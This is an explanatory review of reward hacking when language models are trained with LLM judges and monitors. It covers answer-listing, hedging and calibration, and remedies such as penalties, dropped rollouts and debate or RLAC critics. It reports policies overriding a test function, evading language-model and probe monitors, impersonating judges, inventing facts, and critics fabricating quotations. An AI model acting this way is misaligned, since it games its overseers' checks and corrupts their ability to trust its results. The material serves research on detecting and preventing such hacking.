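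Good average calibration is also not enough for a user who wants to act only on reliable answers. A policy that is right 40 percent of the time and always states 0.40 is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping errors at or below 5 percent. For RLCR on mathematics, the share was 0.8 percent. Their method, which compares confidences across questions and rewards the policy for placing right answers above a cutoff and wrong ones below it, raised the share to 42.4 percent with the same accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, though, its accuracy was 53.6 percent, compared with 56.6 percent for RLCR.

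### Why a list defeats the confidence score

In the HotpotQA experiment, Damani and colleagues checked answers by exact string match, so a list could not pass. But if an LLM judge accepts any list containing the true answer, the complete list of five causes is always marked "correct", so the policy can state it with a confidence of 1 and earn 1.00. The honest single answer earns 0.16. The list earned 2.5 times as much as the single answer under correctness credit alone, and it earns more than six times as much when confidence is also scored.

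The basic comparison is the same with a less tolerant judge. If the judge accepts complete lists with probability *a*, the policy does best by stating *a* as its confidence. It then earns *a*² on average, which exceeds 0.16 whenever *a* is above 0.40, the same threshold as before. The policy learns to predict the judge's verdict, so a mechanic who reads "confidence: 1" after the list still doesn't know which part to replace.

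RLCR therefore also needs a rule that allows only one answer. For example, the response could have a marked field for the answer, with a penalty for giving a second answer, and a separate field for the confidence. A vague answer would also deserve high confidence, so RLCR would still need the specificity check from the pathology study.

Keeping the confidence in its own field also means it can be hidden from the correctness judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on answers with and without expressions of doubt. Most judges gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt, even though the doubt did not affect whether the answer was correct. Larger models were less sensitive to it. Those judges are now old, but the finding suggests a policy can lose reward for "probably a worn bearing" even when nobody has added a penalty for hedging.

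### What hedging in ordinary prose is worth

How much a penalty on hedging would harm users depends on how well hedges mark wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured this in five open-weight models without asking the models to state their confidence. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail, and two people coded the wording of the replies.

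Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64.0 percent of the time versus 40.2 percent. But 75.3 percent of wrong answers had no hedge, so a user who double-checked only the hedged answers would have missed them. The models also hedged 11.1 percent of their correct answers. When a question lacked a key detail and the model guessed wrong, it hedged 27.3 percent of the time, not clearly more than the 22.3 percent for wrong answers to complete questions.

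A standard measure of such a signal is the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Spontaneous hedging scored 0.56. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, stated confidence scored 0.69 after RLCR and 0.50 after correctness training. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ.

Removing spontaneous hedges would thus deprive users of a weak warning, though a trained confidence score could probably more than replace it. This is an inference, because Sadi and colleagues studied finished models and did not train any with a penalty. Their results may also understate hedging. They put words such as "likely" in the same middle category as plain statements, and they asked the models for concise answers, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt.

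### Questions that call for a list

Sometimes a list is the right answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A doctor might suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone and order a test for each. The doctor needs this list of possible conditions, called a differential diagnosis, to choose the tests, and a model trained to name only the most likely condition would not provide it. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (2025) makes the same case for medical models in general and trains them to give ranked lists.

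The reward still has to keep the list short and informative, as the ranking formula for pathology diagnoses is meant to do. *Med-R³* (2025) uses a simpler rule, giving 2 points for a fully correct answer, 1 for several answers of which at least one is right, and 0 for a wrong answer. On the pump question, naming the bearing earns 0.80 on average, naming two causes earns 0.65, and naming all five earns 1.00. Partial credit discourages lists when the policy gives one answer a probability above 50 percent, but below that the longest list earns the most on average.

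Puri and colleagues avoid this by requiring the policy to give exactly *K* different answers, each with its own confidence. The policy earns one point per correct answer, minus the average squared error of the confidences. When a question has only one right answer, the confidences may not add up to more than 1. On the pump question, an honest reply earns 0.16 with one cause, 0.62 with three and 0.85 with five. The developer has to set the number of answers because the policy would otherwise choose the longest list.

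Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three diagnoses per patient, using cases where several conditions could count as correct. Its sets contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three replies sampled from a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. However, its first diagnosis was correct only 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the single-answer model. A developer who needs one answer should therefore not train a model to give lists and then use the first entry.

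The confidence a model assigns to each answer matters as much as which answers it lists. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), models assign probabilities to four possible diagnoses and are scored on how well they distribute them. Several open-weight and medical models scored below zero on this measure because they often spread their confidence poorly, even when the list included a plausible diagnosis.

Training on the confidences did not fully solve this either. On the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, Puri and colleagues' model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, as if one of them had to be right, even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30 percent of the time.

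## Detecting listing during training and adding a critic

Under most of the rewards described so far, some reply that doesn't commit to an answer scores higher than an honest answer, and the average reward rises when the policy finds it. A developer therefore has to measure things that don't count towards the reward. If these measurements reveal listing, the developer can penalize the lists, leave them out of training, or use a second model to generate arguments against them.

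### What to measure during a run

The simplest measurements are the average number of candidate answers per reply and the share of replies that name exactly one. A language model can do the counting, and its mistakes matter less than they would in a reward, because training doesn't reward the policy for exploiting them. The developer can also score the replies with the training judge, with a stricter judge not used in training, and with the training judge again after cutting each reply to its first answer.

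The numbers below are invented. At first, every reply from the policy names only the worn bearing. As training continues, a growing share of replies give the complete list, with the bearing first. The training judge accepts every complete list, and the stricter judge rejects them all.

| Training step | Answers per reply | Replies with one answer | Credit, training judge | Credit, stricter judge | Credit, first answer only |
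|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 80% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 20% | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The reward more than doubles, but the policy's first answer is right exactly as often as before. As Puri and colleagues note, giving credit for a set of *K* candidates when only one answer is right is the same as checking whether any of *K* attempts succeeds. The gap between 0.88 and 0.40 at step 300 comes from the extra attempts. If the policy had become better at diagnosing pumps, all three scores would have risen.

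A vague answer counts as one answer, so the cut doesn't remove it, and only the stricter judge would reveal a shift to vague answers. The order of the list also matters. If the lists were in random order, the first answer would be right only 24 percent of the time at step 300, even though the policy's ability to answer had not changed.

Several projects track similar gaps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades replies to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. It also records the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. A judge that is always too generous or too harsh shifts its score curve by a constant, so a gap that changes during training is the warning sign.

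*SeekJudge* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, gives every training rollout a second verdict from a rule-based check. With one judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points over 75 steps while the rule-based rate rose by only 5.1, leaving 25.0 points of the apparent progress unconfirmed. With the paper's proposed judge, 4.2 points were unconfirmed. A third judge was stricter than the rule-based check throughout, yet its pass rate rose 2.9 points more than the rule-based rate.

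To detect listing, the second judge needs stricter instructions, not just a stronger model, because a stronger model with the same loose instructions would still accept the list. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns that weak judges may pass wrong answers when they are very long, which is a reason to record reply length as well.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the replies that the training reward scores higher than the earlier model's reply to the same question, and measures what share of them are hacks. In the invented run, all of these higher-scoring replies are lists.

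If the first-answer score stays flat during training, the judge may be at fault, or the policy may have reached its limit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested this by repeating its training with true labels in place of the judge. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), after staying flat under the judge. A developer with reference answers and a strict rule for comparing answers against them could run the same control on a sample of questions.

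### Penalizing a flagged reply or dropping it

Once a detector flags a rollout for listing answers, the developer can subtract a penalty from the rollout's reward or drop it from the update. A dropped rollout gets no advantage and does not count towards the group's average.

In the earlier group, seven rollouts name single causes and the eighth lists all five. Without a detector, the list's average advantage is +1.40. If the detector catches 90 percent of lists and the penalty cancels their correctness credit, a caught list averages −0.56 and lists as a whole average −0.36. If the developer drops caught lists instead, those lists have no effect, but the missed ones keep their full advantage, so the overall average is +0.14. Dropping therefore slows the growth of listing to a tenth of its former rate without reversing it, while the penalty reverses it as long as the detector catches more than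 about 72 percent of lists.

When the detector mistakes a correct single answer for a list, dropping the answer is safer than penalizing it. A penalty can train the policy against a correct answer, while dropping it only loses a training example.

Neither penalizing nor dropping rollouts helps once all eight list every cause and the detector catches them all. A flat penalty lowers every reward equally, so the advantages are still zero, and dropping every rollout leaves nothing to train on.

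### What monitor errors cost in a coding experiment

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compare the two remedies in training runs. They call the detector a monitor. The paper extends a smaller benchmark they posted in December 2025. Neither study tests listing.

Both studies train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. Code earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The problem text mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, and if the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real one. In the 2025 benchmark, models trained without intervention exploited this loophole on about 79 percent of test problems.

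Penalizing the replies that a perfect monitor flagged reduced the hacking rate to about zero, and dropping them reduced it to 0.9 percent. The monitor did not flag replies that solved the problem but also replaced the test function, so training kept reinforcing that habit. When the monitor made random errors, penalties prevented more hacking, but the model's programming performance fell about 2.3 points less with dropping at equal monitor accuracy. This matches the arithmetic for lists, though each setting had only three runs.

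The 2026 study used ten runs per setting and more realistic monitors. One was a 235-billion-parameter language model, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Most runs still learned the hack when either monitor was used to trigger penalties. Simulated monitors that were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time, but made random errors, did at least as well as the real ones. The policy could find a pattern in the real monitors' mistakes and exploit it.

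Even random errors by the monitor weaken the incentive to work honestly. Wong and colleagues calculate the effect for a monitor with 90 percent accuracy and a penalty of 3 points. A hack earns 0.8 points on average, because one in ten escapes detection. An honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time earns about 1.25 points after false alarms. By the same arithmetic, honest work earns more than hacking only if the monitor's error rate is less than half the policy's success rate. The monitor must therefore be right more than 82.5 percent of the time at a success rate of 35 percent, and more than 90 percent of the time at a success rate of 20 percent.

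Harder problems therefore need a better monitor, just as listing gains most on harder questions. Easier training problems reduced hacking in the experiment. Without a monitor, 60 percent of runs learned the hack on the easy set and 100 percent on the hard set, and the runs that learned it on the easy set did so about 70 steps later on average. Mixing in questions the policy can already answer might also delay listing, though nobody has tested this.

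### How the policy evaded the monitors

Hacked replies included more justification in runs with the language-model monitor. About 29 percent of them had an explanation after the code, compared with 5 percent in unmonitored runs, and the share that printed test cases with labels rose from 5 to 21 percent. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the monitor's mistakes, so no single trick explains how the replies evaded it.

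The evasion also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three runs, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other models on the same replies fell by 30 to 34 percent. This makes any measurement that relies on a held-out judge less reliable. Counting answers may be more reliable because it is a narrower task than detecting reward hacking from the general description these monitors received.

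Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, the policy first found hacks the probe already missed, then changed its activations so that the probe missed more. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and worth up to twice the correctness credit, the model deteriorated in 40 percent of runs until it gave only wrong answers. Dropping rollouts flagged by the probe prevented the change in activations, though the policy could still use hacks the probe had always missed. Dropping rollouts flagged by the language-model monitor had no such benefit.

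The behavior most similar to listing appeared in another of the study's tasks, writing one-paragraph biographies. The reward combined the number of checkable facts, the share of those facts that were true and the quality of the writing. When the researchers doubled the weight on the number of facts, the policy padded its biographies with invented dates and lists of made-up examples. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1.

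| Training | Number of facts | Share true | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on facts | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, first monitor | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, improved monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Both monitors in the table are language models. The improved version used a more capable model, a lower threshold for flagging a reply, and easier training questions. The first two changes mattered most.

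This reward also included what the researchers call a coherence penalty, which did not prevent the padding. They had added it after the policy began writing extremely simple statements, and it lowered the reward for text below a certain reading level. A sentence crammed with invented facts has a high reading level, so the penalty does not apply to it. This kind of penalty would not prevent a list of causes either.

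### Training against a critic

A monitor applies the same test throughout training, so the policy has time to learn where the test fails. A critic can change along with the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) means training on a language model's verdicts.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The tasks were competition math problems, and the judge had no reference answers. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favorable votes.

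In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique arguing against it. The judge saw both before voting. If the solution received a reward of *r*, the critique received 1 − *r*, apart from penalties for format and length. Training updated the policy in both roles.

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the absent critic and declared the answer correct. Almost all did by 60 percent of the way through. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

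With debate, the reward rose less, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers, but that is a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. These figures come from three judge-alone runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

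Debate's steadier accuracy matters more than its higher peak, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and stopping the baseline too late loses much of the gain. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train solutions.

In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they would keep only the first answer at deployment and discard the critique. The critic may therefore exaggerate or lie, as long as training against it produces correct answers.

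The critic learned to manipulate the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess, but left the critic's hidden reasoning unlimited. At 150 words, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language, but accuracy remained stable. The limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

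Using a critic also requires a judge that can follow the argument. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, the critic often won by inventing quotations from the solution. Giving the policy a turn to answer the critique raised accuracy nearly to the level of debate with the normal judge.

Simpler changes did not work. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps, which made them easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and made it fall faster afterwards. In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn alongside the policy did not improve on the baseline.

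Kenton and colleagues also found that the reward carried over to new problems better when it came from a judge than when it came from true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model that learned to list answers on one question would easily do the same on others.

### A critic whose claims an outside check can test

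In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *RLAC* (2026), the critic names one specific error that the reply probably contains. An external check then determines whether the error is there, so the critic does not have to persuade a judge. If the error is there, the critic earns 1 and the reply earns 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

This replaces a long checklist with its hardest item. If *R*(*a*, *c*) is 1 when reply *a* meets criterion *c* and 0 when it does not, the reply meets every criterion exactly when the lowest of these values is 1. The policy π and the critic κ therefore pull in opposite directions:

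$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;c\sim\kappa}\bigl[R(a,c)\bigr]$$

Wu and colleagues tested RLAC on biographies, checking facts against Wikipedia. After RLAC training, an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies got 88.9 percent of its facts right, compared with 65.3 percent before training and 86.7 percent after training that checked every fact. RLAC used about 77,000 checks, while checking every fact took 439,000. RLAC also improved a model's programming, with test cases in place of facts.

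A second experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter model, shows why the critic has to keep learning and why the check has to be reliable.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Random verdicts in place of the check | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

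With the fixed critic, the policy had the highest share of correct facts, but only because it wrote fewer facts, both correct and incorrect. A policy that avoids criticism by saying less is moving towards non-commitment, and a developer who recorded only the share of correct facts would miss this.

### How a critic could attack a list

A critic can easily find a false claim in a list. If the reply blames all five pump causes, at least four of its claims are false, and RLAC's rules require the critic to name only one. If the critic picks a listed cause at random and the check compares it with the reference answer, the complete list is rewarded only when the critic picks the true cause. Its expected reward is therefore 0.20, compared with 0.40 for naming the bearing. No list can earn more than the best single answer, which is also the case when the coherence score multiplies the credit. A critic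 that picks better than at random lowers the list's reward further.

A reply that joins the causes with "or" no longer asserts the wrong ones, so the critic has to object that it doesn't choose between them. The external check would then have to test whether a reply commits to one cause. If the answer is vague, the critic could name a wrong cause that fits it equally well, as the pathology researchers did with their lists of rejected diagnoses.

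In a debate, the critic could write, "The reply names five causes, but the question asks for one." This objection fits any of the word limits and requires no knowledge of pumps. The judge can confirm it by reading the reply, so the critic has less need to bluff. But a judge told to pass any reply that contains the reference answer might agree with the critic and still accept the list.

No published experiment appears to have tested a critic against listing. Kenton and colleagues used problems with a single solution and took the last boxed result as the final answer, so their accuracy figures do not measure the number of candidates in a reply. In RLAC's biography task, a good reply contains many facts, but they are not alternative answers to the same question.

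A critic could also attack honest uncertainty. Given the reply "Most likely a worn bearing, at about 40 percent", the critic could object that the reply is unsure, and it would get more reward whenever the judge accepted the objection. Instructions may not prevent this. Kenton and colleagues told the critic in most runs to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. Hiding the separate confidence field from the critic, as from the correctness judge, would be safer.
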